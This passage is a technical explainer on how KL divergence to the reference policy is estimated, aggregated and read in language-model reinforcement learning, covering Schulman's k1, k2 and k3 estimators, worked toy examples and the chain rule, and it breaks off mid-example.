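# Estimating and reading KL divergence to the reference policy in language model reinforcement learning

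## What KL to the reference policy measures

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning of language models, researchers use it to track how far a model has moved from a fixed earlier model, the reference policy, which is usually the model training started from. Training programs commonly log KL alongside the reward, and many also subtract a multiple of it from the reward to discourage drift.

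A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Researchers treat a language model as a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy π.

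Training runs in a loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring function gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labelers pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained the reward model on those picks. In reasoning RL, the reward comes from a checker, such as a program that compares the response to a math problem with the known answer. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the two as the same loop with different sources of reward, though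 common practice for the KL penalty now differs between them.

### Why training keeps a reference policy

Reward alone is a poor specification of a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a better reward would not change this. They argue that nobody would want a model that produces only the top-scoring text, even if that text were the best one. They concede that for a task like translation, a user may care only about getting one good output.

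Ziegler and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they trained a GPT-2 model without the KL penalty to continue passages from books, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The model continued three unrelated passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly", followed by "easily" several times. The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. They also tried a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the output, and got more varied gibberish. Closeness to a pretrained model works better as a constraint because the model contains information about English, which randomness alone does not.

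Their other reasons for the constraint are more specific to RLHF. A reward model learns from text that the original model wrote, so its scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from such text. In the style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The first reason is much weaker when the reward comes from a checker, because a correct answer is still correct if the model reached it in an odd way. Lambert explains the penalty's smaller role in recent training in roughly this way, saying that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

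The reference policy is a saved set of parameters that the optimizer does not update. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Two runs that end at the same policy can log different KL values if they use different reference policies.

### The definition and its two directions

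For a given prompt x, the KL from policy to reference is

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y | x) · [log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x)],

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The bracket is the log-ratio of the response. It is positive when the policy makes the response more probable than the reference does, and negative when the policy makes it less probable. KL is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

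Exponentiating the KL divergence gives the geometric average of how many times more probable the policy's responses are under the policy than under the reference. This factor is about 2.7 at 1 nat and about 22,000 at 10 nats, the level that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their sentiment task. Modest shifts at many tokens can produce such a large factor because they multiply over the whole continuation.

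As a toy example, suppose each response is a single token from a vocabulary of three. Let the policy be π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the reference be ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Token | π | ref | log π − log ref | Term in KL(π‖ref) | Term in KL(ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
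| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.085 | 0.092 |

Two of the three log-ratios are negative, but the total is still positive. KL is never negative for any pair of distributions, and it is zero only when the two are identical. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = ref/π and averaging over the policy turns the left side into −KL(π‖ref). The right side becomes the total probability that the reference assigns to responses the policy can produce, minus 1. This is at most 0, so KL is at least 0.

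The last column swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference. KL(π‖ref) is the reverse KL and KL(ref‖π) is the forward KL. Some papers swap these names, so it helps to check which distribution the samples come from. Here, "KL" without a qualifier means the reverse KL. People also say "KL distance", which is imprecise because a true distance is the same in both directions.

In the toy case the two directions nearly agree, at 0.085 and 0.092 nats, because the distributions are close. They differ more when one distribution gives almost no probability to a token that is fairly likely under the other. If training nearly removes token C, so that π = (0.7, 0.299, 0.001) with the reference unchanged, the reverse KL is 0.23 nats and the forward KL is 0.89. As C's probability under the policy falls further towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL levels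 off near 0.24 because the policy hardly ever produces the token whose log-ratio has become extreme. If the two distributions are exchanged, so that the policy produces C a fifth of the time and the reference almost never does, the reverse KL is 0.89.

Reverse KL penalizes a policy for writing text the reference would rarely write, while forward KL penalizes it for no longer writing what the reference does write. Lambert uses the standard labels, mode-seeking for reverse KL and mass-covering for forward KL, and notes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL from the training data to the model. Reinforcement learning uses reverse KL partly for convenience, because the training loop already generates responses from the policy and the same responses can be used to estimate the KL.

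### The penalized objective and its optimum

The penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a 2017 conference, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. Their models were small recurrent networks that wrote melodies and text encodings of molecules. Rules of music theory supplied the reward in the first case, and a fixed copy of the pretrained network served as the prior. Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to a pretrained language model with a reward learned from human choices, and RLHF inherited it from them. In the usual notation, training maximizes

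J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖ref),

with the average over prompts and over the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets how much reward a nat of drift must bring in to be worth it.

Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme that only adds log ref to the reward. This favours responses that are probable under the reference, but the best policy under it is deterministic. KL equals the average of −log ref under the policy minus the policy's entropy (0.887 − 0.802 = 0.085 in the toy case). Subtracting KL from the reward therefore also rewards entropy, so the best policy stays spread out.

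That best policy has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(reward(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives β log π* − β log ref + β log Z, and substitute that into J. The log ref terms cancel and leave, for each prompt,

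J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is optimal only when the KL is zero, that is, when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of this proof and traces the result to the literature on control as inference.

Suppose the reference policy is the toy distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and token A earns a reward of 1 while B and C earn 0. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, the optimal policy is about (0.73, 0.16, 0.11), and its KL to the reference is 0.11 nats. With β = 10, the optimal policy stays close to the reference, at (0.525, 0.285, 0.190). With β = 0.1, token A has more than 99.99% of the probability, but the KL is still only 0.69 nats because A already had probability 0.5 under the reference. B and C stay in a three-to-two ratio in all three cases, because the optimal policy preserves the relative probabilities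 of responses that earn the same reward.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On this view, the penalty gives training a whole distribution to aim at, which they use to explain why penalized models stay fluent and varied. They admit that this view offers little help in choosing β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula to train directly on human preferences. At the optimum, a response's log-ratio equals its reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the method treats β times the log-ratio as the reward.

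The optimal policy therefore has a positive KL unless every response to a prompt earns the same reward. Real runs can fall short of that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward at various KLs by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their policies were still well below that reward, and longer training closed most of the gap. They couldn't make the estimate at larger KLs because it required too much computation.

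### Penalty and diagnostic

KL can enter training as a penalty, which changes what the policy learns. It can also be plotted during training, which affects the run only if a person, or a controller that adjusts β, reacts to it. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty, but KL can still be plotted. Lambert shows the public log of one such run, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of the open model OLMo-2-7B. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL to the reference rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he considers healthy. He says practitioners monitor the curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

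To chart the KL, the program must keep the reference policy available and run it over the policy's responses. The same KL value means different things in runs with and without a penalty. With a penalty, it partly reflects the tradeoff that β sets between reward and drift. At β = 0 there is no such tradeoff and π* is no longer the target, so the KL measures how far the optimizer happened to move the policy. A chart needs an accurate KL value, while a penalty needs a gradient that pushes the policy in the right direction.

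### Why the logged number is an estimate

The toy sum has three terms, but a language model's sum has one for every possible response. The GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in the sentiment task give more than 10^112 possible responses. If responses can be of any length, the set is infinite. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but should not be expected for neural language models. Z(x) is a sum over the same set of responses, so π* is also hard to compute, even though its formula is simple.

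Training programs instead estimate the KL from responses sampled from the policy. They compute each response's log-probability under both models and average the differences, called log-ratios, usually over many prompts as well. This average approaches the true KL as the number of responses grows, but individual log-ratios vary widely, so an estimate from a finite batch is noisy. In the toy case, the true KL is 0.085, but a single draw gives 0.336, −0.405 or −0.693. On average, three draws in ten fall below zero, even though KL divergence cannot be negative.

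## The three sample estimators and how they are derived

John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO reinforcement learning algorithm, set out the usual estimators in a short blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). He called them k1, k2 and k3. Each gives an estimate of the KL from one sampled response, and all three depend only on the ratio

r = ref(y | x) / π(y | x),

which is above 1 when the reference makes the response more probable than the policy does. Schulman's own letters are q for the policy and p for the reference, because his post concerns any two distributions and does not mention language models.

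Schulman gives convenience as a reason to estimate KL, in addition to the computation an exact sum requires. Code that stores only the log-probability of each sample is simpler than code that stores whole distributions, and he considers this approach reasonable when KL is just a diagnostic.

He judges an estimator by its bias and its variance. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples, weighted by their probabilities, equals the true value. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a single-sample estimate typically is from that average. Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation by √n but does not change the bias.

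### k1, the log-ratio

Since KL is the average log-ratio over the policy's responses, the log-ratio of one response is already an unbiased estimate:

k1 = log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x) = −log r.

The trouble with k1 is its noise when the policy is close to the reference. Write r = 1 + ε, so that ε is the relative difference between the two probabilities. For small ε,

−log r ≈ −ε + ε²/2.

Over the policy's samples, ε averages zero, so the −ε term adds nothing to the mean, and the KL is about half the average of ε². In a single sample, though, −ε is much larger in magnitude than ε²/2 and accounts for nearly all the variance. That variance is about the average of ε², which is twice the KL. The standard deviation of k1 is therefore about √(2 · KL), or √(2/KL) times the KL. This ratio grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference. At a KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of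 a single sample is about 20 times the KL.

Schulman gives a shorter explanation: k1 has high variance because it is negative for half of the samples, while KL is always positive. Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, objects that the sign of an average does not determine the signs of individual samples, and that mixed signs alone do not explain high variance. Zhang attributes the variance to extreme values of the log-ratio, together with cancellation between positive and negative samples. The objection is mostly right. If a quantity is negative half the time, its standard deviation must be at least as large as its mean, but in Schulman's tests the standard deviation of k1 reaches 20 times the mean. Extreme values are not necessary either, because k1 follows an ordinary bell curve in those tests and the first-order term −ε is enough to explain the high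 variance.

### k2, half the squared log-ratio

Schulman wrote the post partly to explain a trick from his own code, which was to average

k2 = ½ (log r)².

Each sample of k2 is half the squared log-ratio of the two probabilities, so it is never negative and measures how far apart they are. For small ε it is about ε²/2, with no noisy first-order term. But the average of k2 is not the KL, and it isn't obvious that the two should be close.

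Schulman's argument uses f-divergences, a family of measures of difference between distributions. To get one, take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average f(r) over samples from the policy. The function −log u gives the KL, and ½ (log u)² gives the average of k2. Near r = 1, any smooth f has the expansion

f(r) ≈ f(1) + f′(1) · (r − 1) + ½ f″(1) · (r − 1)².

Since f(1) is zero and r − 1 averages zero, only the last term contributes to the average. So close to the reference, an f-divergence depends on f only through its second derivative at 1. The second derivative of −log u is 1/u², and that of ½ (log u)² is (1 − log u)/u². Both equal 1 at u = 1, so the KL and the average of k2 agree to second order.

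Schulman states the result for a distribution with parameters θ, where θ is the displacement from the reference. The KL and the average of k2 have the same leading term, ½ θᵀFθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move. They differ only in terms of third order and higher in θ.

The function ½ (log u)² is convex only up to u = e, because its second derivative is negative beyond that point. The average of k2 is therefore not a true f-divergence if the reference makes some responses more than about 2.7 times as probable as the policy does. Schulman's approximation near the reference still holds, since it depends only on the curvature at u = 1.

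Further away, the bias follows from an exact identity:

average of k2 = ½ · (variance of k1 + KL²).

The average of k2 is half the sum of the variance of k1 and the squared KL. Near the reference, the variance is about 2 · KL and the squared KL is negligible, so the average of k2 is close to the KL. But the average is never below KL²/2, so it overstates every KL above 2 nats. Amini and colleagues measured a KL of 6.76 nats over whole responses for a GPT-2 model they had tuned to write positive film reviews. The average of k2 over the same responses would be at least 22.8. k2 is much better suited to single tokens, where the divergence is usually small.

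### k3 and its control variate

Schulman then looked for an estimator with the low noise of k2 and no bias. The standard method is a control variate, a term that averages zero and tends to be low when the estimator is high. Adding it cancels some of the noise and leaves the mean alone. He used r − 1. Its mean is zero because the policy's probabilities cancel:

average of r = Σ π(y | x) · ref(y | x) / π(y | x) = Σ ref(y | x) = 1.

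So −log r + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimator of the KL for every fixed λ, and setting λ = 0 gives k1.

The control variate r − 1 also has a negative covariance with k1 whenever the policy and the reference differ, so a small enough positive λ reduces the variance, provided that r has a finite variance. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance is −[KL(π‖ref) + KL(ref‖π)]. Since r − 1 has mean zero, the covariance is the average of −log r · (r − 1), which is the average of −r log r + log r. The factor r converts an average over the policy into an average over the reference, so the first term averages to −KL(ref‖π). The second term averages to −KL(π‖ref).

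Schulman could have looked for the λ with the lowest variance, but the answer depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. He chose λ = 1 for a different reason. Since log r ≤ r − 1 for every positive r, the resulting estimator is never negative:

k3 = (r − 1) − log r ≥ 0.

The line r − 1 is tangent to the curve log r at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so k3, the vertical gap between them, is never negative. The gap between a convex function (here −log r) and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence. No other coefficient λ on r − 1 guarantees a nonnegative estimate. With λ = 0.9, for example, the line crosses the curve at r = 1, and the estimator is negative for r slightly above 1.

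Adding r − 1 = ε to k1 cancels the −ε term and leaves about ε²/2. k3 therefore has nearly the same small values as k2 when the policy is close to the reference, but its mean is exactly the KL. k3 has the same mean as k1 because the control variate raises k1's negative samples and lowers its positive ones, though Zhang notes that one might expect an estimator that is always positive to have a larger mean.

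### Conditions for an unbiased k3

The proof that r averages 1 sums only over responses that the policy can produce, so the sum equals 1 only if the policy gives positive probability to every response that has positive probability under the reference. Amini and colleagues point out that this differs from the condition for a finite KL, which requires the reference to be positive wherever the policy is. A language model normally satisfies both conditions because it gives every token some probability, but sampling that discards unlikely tokens can violate the first, which k3 requires.

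Suppose the policy in the three-token example never produces token C, so that π = (0.7, 0.3, 0) while ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The true KL is 0.236 nats, and k1 still averages to it. The mean of r is now 0.8, so k3 averages only 0.036, which is too low by 0.2, the reference probability of the missing token. No sample of k3 is negative, so a reader could not detect the error from the k3 values alone.

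The samples must also come from the policy whose log-probabilities enter the formula. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3 for each token, the result on tokens from any other source is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

Inverting the ratio has a similar effect and is an easy mistake to make. Zhang's notes define r as policy over reference in one place and reference over policy in another. In the original three-token example, putting π/ref into the k3 formula and averaging over policy samples gives 0.078, which is close enough to the true 0.085 that the error could easily go unnoticed.

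### The estimators on three tokens

With π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the estimators take these values:

| Token | π | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Mean over π | | 1 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

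For token A, the control variate is −0.286, which lowers the estimate from 0.336 to 0.051. For token C, it is 1, which raises the estimate from −0.693 to 0.307. k1 and k3 have the same mean, but k3's standard deviation is about a fifth of k1's.

k2 is about 6% too low here, yet it has the smallest standard deviation, so it can still be the most accurate choice for a small sample. The expected squared error of an average over n samples is the squared bias plus the variance divided by n. By this measure, k2 beats k3 up to about 110 samples in the toy case and beats k1 up to about 5,900. With more samples than that, its bias dominates.

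Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, saw the same tradeoff in a simulation with small discrete distributions, where they measured squared error over 100 repetitions. With few samples, k2 had a lower error than k1, but its error levelled off as the sample grew because of its bias. k3 had a lower error than k1 overall.

### Schulman's Gaussian tests

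Schulman compared the estimators on two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The policy's curve had its centre at 0 and the reference's at either 0.1 or 1. For such curves the KL is half the squared distance between the centres, so he could check the estimates against exact values of 0.005 and 0.5. His code drew ten million samples. The standard deviations here are for one sample, as a multiple of the true KL:

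| True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 | Bias of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |

k1 and k3 had no bias in either test. The practical difference is easiest to see in sample sizes. To bring the standard deviation of the average down to 10% of a KL of 0.005, k1 needs about 40,000 samples and k3 about 200. At a KL of 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 about 290. k2 can't get within 10% at that KL with any number of samples, because its bias alone is 25%. The bias is also upwards here, while in the three-token example it is downwards, so a user of k2 cannot assume that it errs in one direction.

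Schulman concludes from the second test that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2, since it has a lower standard deviation and no bias. That is fair for these tests, but the largest KL he tried was 0.5 nats. At that KL, k3's advantage over k1 in standard deviation had fallen from a factor of 14 to about 1.2.

Because both distributions are Gaussian, the comparison can be extended with exact formulas. If their means are a distance d apart, the standard deviation of k1 is d and that of k3 is √(exp(d²) − 1 − d²). These formulas reproduce Schulman's figures. The two standard deviations cross at a KL of about 0.63 nats, slightly above the KL in his second test. At 2 nats the relative standard deviation is 1 for k1 and 3.5 for k3. At 4.5 nats it is 0.67 for k1 and 20 for k3, which is as high as k1's at 0.005 nats.

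### Why the advantage of k3 shrinks

The control variate works by cancelling −ε, which is accurate only while log r and r − 1 are nearly equal, and the gap between them widens quickly as r grows. If a response is 100 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, −log r is −4.6 while r − 1 is 99. Adding 99 to cancel −4.6 adds far more noise than it removes, even though such responses are rare among the policy's samples.

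The effect of the coefficient is easy to write down. The variance of −log r + λ(r − 1) for one sample is

variance of k1 + λ² · variance of r − 2λ · [KL(π‖ref) + KL(ref‖π)],

and it is lowest at

λ* = [KL(π‖ref) + KL(ref‖π)] / variance of r.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the rule that a control variate reduces variance only if its coefficient lies between zero and twice the optimum, λ*. The coefficient of k3 is 1, so k3 has lower variance than k1 exactly when λ* is above one half. This is equivalent to the variance of r being less than twice the sum of the forward and reverse KLs.

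In the three-token example, λ* is 0.86. Using it instead of 1 would halve the standard deviation of k3, from 0.076 to 0.038. In Schulman's first Gaussian test, λ* is 0.995, so a coefficient of 1 is nearly optimal. In his second test, λ* is 0.58, and using it would lower the relative standard deviation from 1.7 to 1.29. At a KL of 2 nats, λ* is 0.07. Amini and colleagues describe 1 as a convenient choice that is not guaranteed in general to do at least as well as k1.

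Amini and colleagues also tested k1 and k3 on whole responses from their film review model, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt in each estimate, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, about 16 times as large. k3 is unbiased in theory, and they attribute its low average to numerical instability in computing r.

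They then estimated the best coefficient from 1,000 samples. This restored the mean of 6.76 but left the standard deviation at 0.16, so the control variate no longer did harm but didn't reduce the variance either. This matches the formula for λ*, which gives a coefficient close to zero when r varies enormously, making the estimator almost the same as k1.

The proof that the estimator is unbiased treats the coefficient λ as fixed. Fitting λ on the same samples that enter the average makes the two dependent, which can bias the estimate. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a different control variate by cross-fitting, which fits each coefficient on separate samples from those it is applied to.

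Most training programs use a fixed formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) names k1 and k3 as the most common estimators in practice. Zhang associates k1 with PPO and k3 with GRPO, a later algorithm that adds the KL penalty directly to the loss. k3 is a sensible default for reading small token-level divergences, but Schulman's results do not justify using it when the policy is far from the reference.

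### Estimating the forward KL

The derivation of k3 carries over to the forward KL, KL(ref‖π), if the samples come from the reference. The roles of the two distributions swap, and π/ref takes the place of r. Since π/ref = 1/r, the estimator is

1/r − 1 + log r.

This estimator is never negative, and it is unbiased if the reference gives positive probability to every response the policy can produce. In the three-token example, its values are 0.064, 0.072 and 0.193. Their average, weighted by the reference's probabilities, is the forward KL of 0.092. The PyTorch function also works for this case if the user swaps the order of the two sets of log-probabilities.

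Training programs seldom generate responses from the reference, however. Schulman gives a version that needs only policy samples. It comes from a general recipe for f-divergences, which is to subtract the tangent at r = 1 and average

f(r) − f′(1) · (r − 1).

With f(u) = −log u this is k3. The forward KL corresponds to f(u) = u log u, whose slope at 1 is 1, so the estimator becomes

r log r − (r − 1).

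On tokens A, B and C it equals 0.045, 0.108 and 0.386, and the average over the policy is again 0.092. Each value is r times the corresponding value in the reference-sample version. This factor corrects for how often the policy produces each token compared with the reference, but adds noise. In this example the standard deviation is 0.10 with policy samples and 0.05 with reference samples.

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) uses this tangent form for one of its KL terms and soft-clips ratios above a threshold to prevent numerical overflow. Clipping limits the effect of very large ratios, but it also changes the mean, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased when ratios can exceed the threshold.

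| Estimator | Samples from | Bias | Sign of one sample | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log r | Policy | None | Positive or negative | High relative to the KL near the reference |
| k2 = ½ (log r)² | Policy | Small near the reference, large far from it | Never negative | Low near the reference |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | Policy | None if π is positive wherever ref is | Never negative | Low near the reference, can far exceed that of k1 further away |
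| Forward KL: 1/r − 1 + log r | Reference | None if ref is positive wherever π is | Never negative | Low near the reference, can be high further away |
| Forward KL: r log r − (r − 1) | Policy | None if π is positive wherever ref is | Never negative | Low near the reference, can be very high further away |

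## From token estimates to one number for a whole response

The estimators k1, k2 and k3 work for any pair of distributions, so they apply to single tokens as well as whole responses. Training programs store log-probabilities token by token, but the KL in the penalized objective compares distributions over whole responses. The chain rule for KL divergence relates the per-token KL to the whole-response KL.

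### The chain rule

Because token probabilities multiply over a response, its log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Write hₜ for the prefix, meaning the prompt and all tokens before position t. Then

log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ | hₜ) − log ref(yₜ | hₜ)].

The sum includes the end-of-text token that the model produces to stop.

Averaged over the policy's responses, the left side is the sequence-level KL. On the right side, hold a prefix fixed for a moment and average over the tokens that the policy might produce next. The log-ratio then averages to the token-level KL at that prefix:

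KLₜ = Σᵥ π(v | hₜ) · [log π(v | hₜ) − log ref(v | hₜ)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖ref) = average, over responses y from the policy, of Σₜ KLₜ.

Amini and colleagues write the same rule as a sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by the probability that the policy's text begins with it.

As an example, take responses of two tokens. At the first position, the policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the KL is 0.085 nats. At the second position, the KL is 0 after A, 0.1 nats after B and 1 nat after C. The sequence-level KL weights these three values by the policy's first-token probabilities, which gives 0.085 + 0.7 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.205 nats.

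That sum must use the policy's weights. Using the reference's weights would give 0.315, which mixes the two directions of KL and in general equals neither. Tang and Munos describe the opposite mistake, which is to add up token-level forward KLs along the policy's responses. This does not give the sequence-level forward KL, because that requires responses from the reference.

No KLₜ is negative, so the total never falls as positions are added. If a program cuts responses off at a length limit, the sum measures the KL between the distributions of text up to that limit, which is at most the KL between the distributions of full responses.

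### k3 on tokens and on whole responses

For k1 the level makes no difference, because the token values add up to the value for the whole response. For k3 it makes a large difference. With rₜ for the ratio ref/π at position t, the token values of k3 add up to

Σₜ (rₜ − 1) − Σₜ log rₜ,

while k3 on the whole response is

(r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T − 1) − Σₜ log rₜ.

Both estimators are unbiased if the policy gives every token nonzero probability. They differ only in the control variate, which sums small deviations in one and multiplies ratios in the other.

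Multiplying the ratios increases the variance much faster than adding them. If the positions were independent and each ratio had variance v, the sum of T ratios would have variance T · v, but their product would have variance (1 + v)ᵀ − 1, which grows exponentially with T. The table shows how large the effect can be, using the Gaussian formulas that reproduce Schulman's tests. It treats the log-ratio at each token as an independent Gaussian draw, with a KL of 0.01 nats per token, and gives the standard deviation of each estimator for one response.

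| Tokens | True KL | k1 | k3 per token, summed | k3 on the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 148 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 12.6 | 1.3 | about 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

These figures are only an illustration, because real log-ratios are neither independent nor Gaussian. Most are close to zero and a few are large. A batch of whole-response k3 values would rarely vary as much as the last column suggests, since the enormous ratios come from responses the policy hardly ever writes. For a typical long response, the product of the token ratios is close to zero and the estimate is about k1 − 1.

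Training code generally estimates KL per token, as PyTorch's k3 function does. Tang and Munos list TRL and Open Instruct among the open-source projects that define their KL losses at the token level. We can therefore infer little about the k3 curve in a typical training log from poor results for k3 on whole responses.

### Sums, means and response length

A per-token estimator doesn't specify how to combine its values into one number. PyTorch's function returns the per-token values uncombined so that the calling code can choose which tokens to include and whether to sum or average them. These choices can change the logged KL by a factor of hundreds.

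For example, a batch might contain one response of 100 tokens with a KL of 0.05 nats each, for a total of 5 nats, and another of 900 tokens at 0.01 nats each, for a total of 9 nats. The last column shows the results if the longer response grows to 1,900 tokens at the same 0.01 nats per token.

| Logged quantity | Calculation | Value | After the longer response grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 14 / 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
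| Mean of the response means | (0.05 + 0.01) / 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mean total per response | (5 + 9) / 2 | 7 | 12 |

After the same change, one curve falls, another stays flat and the third rises. Only the mean total per response estimates the sequence-level KL. Multiplying the mean over all tokens by the mean response length gives the same value, here 0.014 · 500 = 7. Multiplying the mean of the response means by that length gives 15 instead of 7, because that average gives a token in a short response more weight than a token in a long one.

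Length matters most in reasoning RL, where responses can grow many times longer during training. If the KL stays at 0.01 nats per token while responses grow from 500 to 8,000 tokens, the sequence-level KL rises from 5 to 80 nats. The policy's distribution over whole responses has then moved much further from the reference policy's, even though the policy may choose tokens at a typical position exactly as it did before.

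Some of the rise can come from the length itself. Suppose the two models differ only in how often they stop. The reference stops with probability 1/500 at each token, and the policy with probability 1/8,000. This difference contributes about 12 nats per response. A program that leaves the end-of-text token out of the sum misses part of this contribution.

The choice of tokens also matters when a model uses tools. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, trained a model that calls a search engine mid-response, and they excluded the search results from the training loss. The policy did not generate those tokens, so k3 on them does not estimate a KL, and including them would also inflate the token count in an average. For the KL penalty, they averaged over the tokens of each response and then over responses in their math runs, but over all tokens in the batch in their search runs. KL figures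 from the two sets of runs may therefore need conversion before being compared.

The same caution applies to the logs of TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, three open-source libraries for this kind of training. Metrics labelled "KL" can differ in the estimator, the tokens included and the way of averaging, and any of these can change between versions. A metric's definition can be checked reliably by reading the code of the version that produced the log, or by computing all three averages from one saved batch and seeing which matches the logged value. Logging the per-token mean over the whole batch together with the mean length avoids the problem, because their product is the sequence-level estimate.

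### Using the full vocabulary at each position

k1 uses the log-ratio of one token per position, although a language model computes probabilities for its entire vocabulary there. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses all of them. It keeps the responses that the policy generated, but at each position it replaces the sampled log-ratio with the exact token-level KL, KLₜ. It then adds up the positions and averages over responses. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellization: replacing a random term with its average given some of the information, in this case the prefix.

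The estimator is unbiased because its average is the right side of the chain rule. It is never negative, even for a single response, because it is a sum of KL divergences. It still has some noise because different responses contain different prefixes, and the two models may disagree more after some prefixes than after others.

Exact token-level KL requires only modest extra arithmetic. Amini and colleagues point out that generating a response already requires a calculation over the whole vocabulary at each position, so summing over it again does not change how the total runtime grows. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and Ba explain that an exact token-level KL needs the full set of outputs from both the policy and the reference at every position, and that modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, one response of 8,000 tokens produces 1.2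 billion numbers per model, or 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas k1 needs 8,000 numbers per model. If KL is only a diagnostic, a program can reduce each position to a single number and discard the rest, provided that it has both models' outputs for that position at the same time. A penalty needs more memory because the optimizer has to differentiate through the policy's outputs.

### When the full-vocabulary estimate is noisier

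Given the prefix, the exact KL at a single position has no sampling noise, so it cannot be noisier than k1 there. Over whole responses, however, its variance can be higher than that of k1, as a small example shows. This contradicts a theorem that Amini and colleagues state, which says the variance is never higher.

Suppose a response consists of a method, A or B, followed by a right or wrong answer. The reference chooses each method half the time. It gets the right answer with probability 0.9 using A and 0.1 using B, so it is right half the time overall. Let the policy be the reference conditioned on the answer being right. The policy then chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and always gives the right answer.

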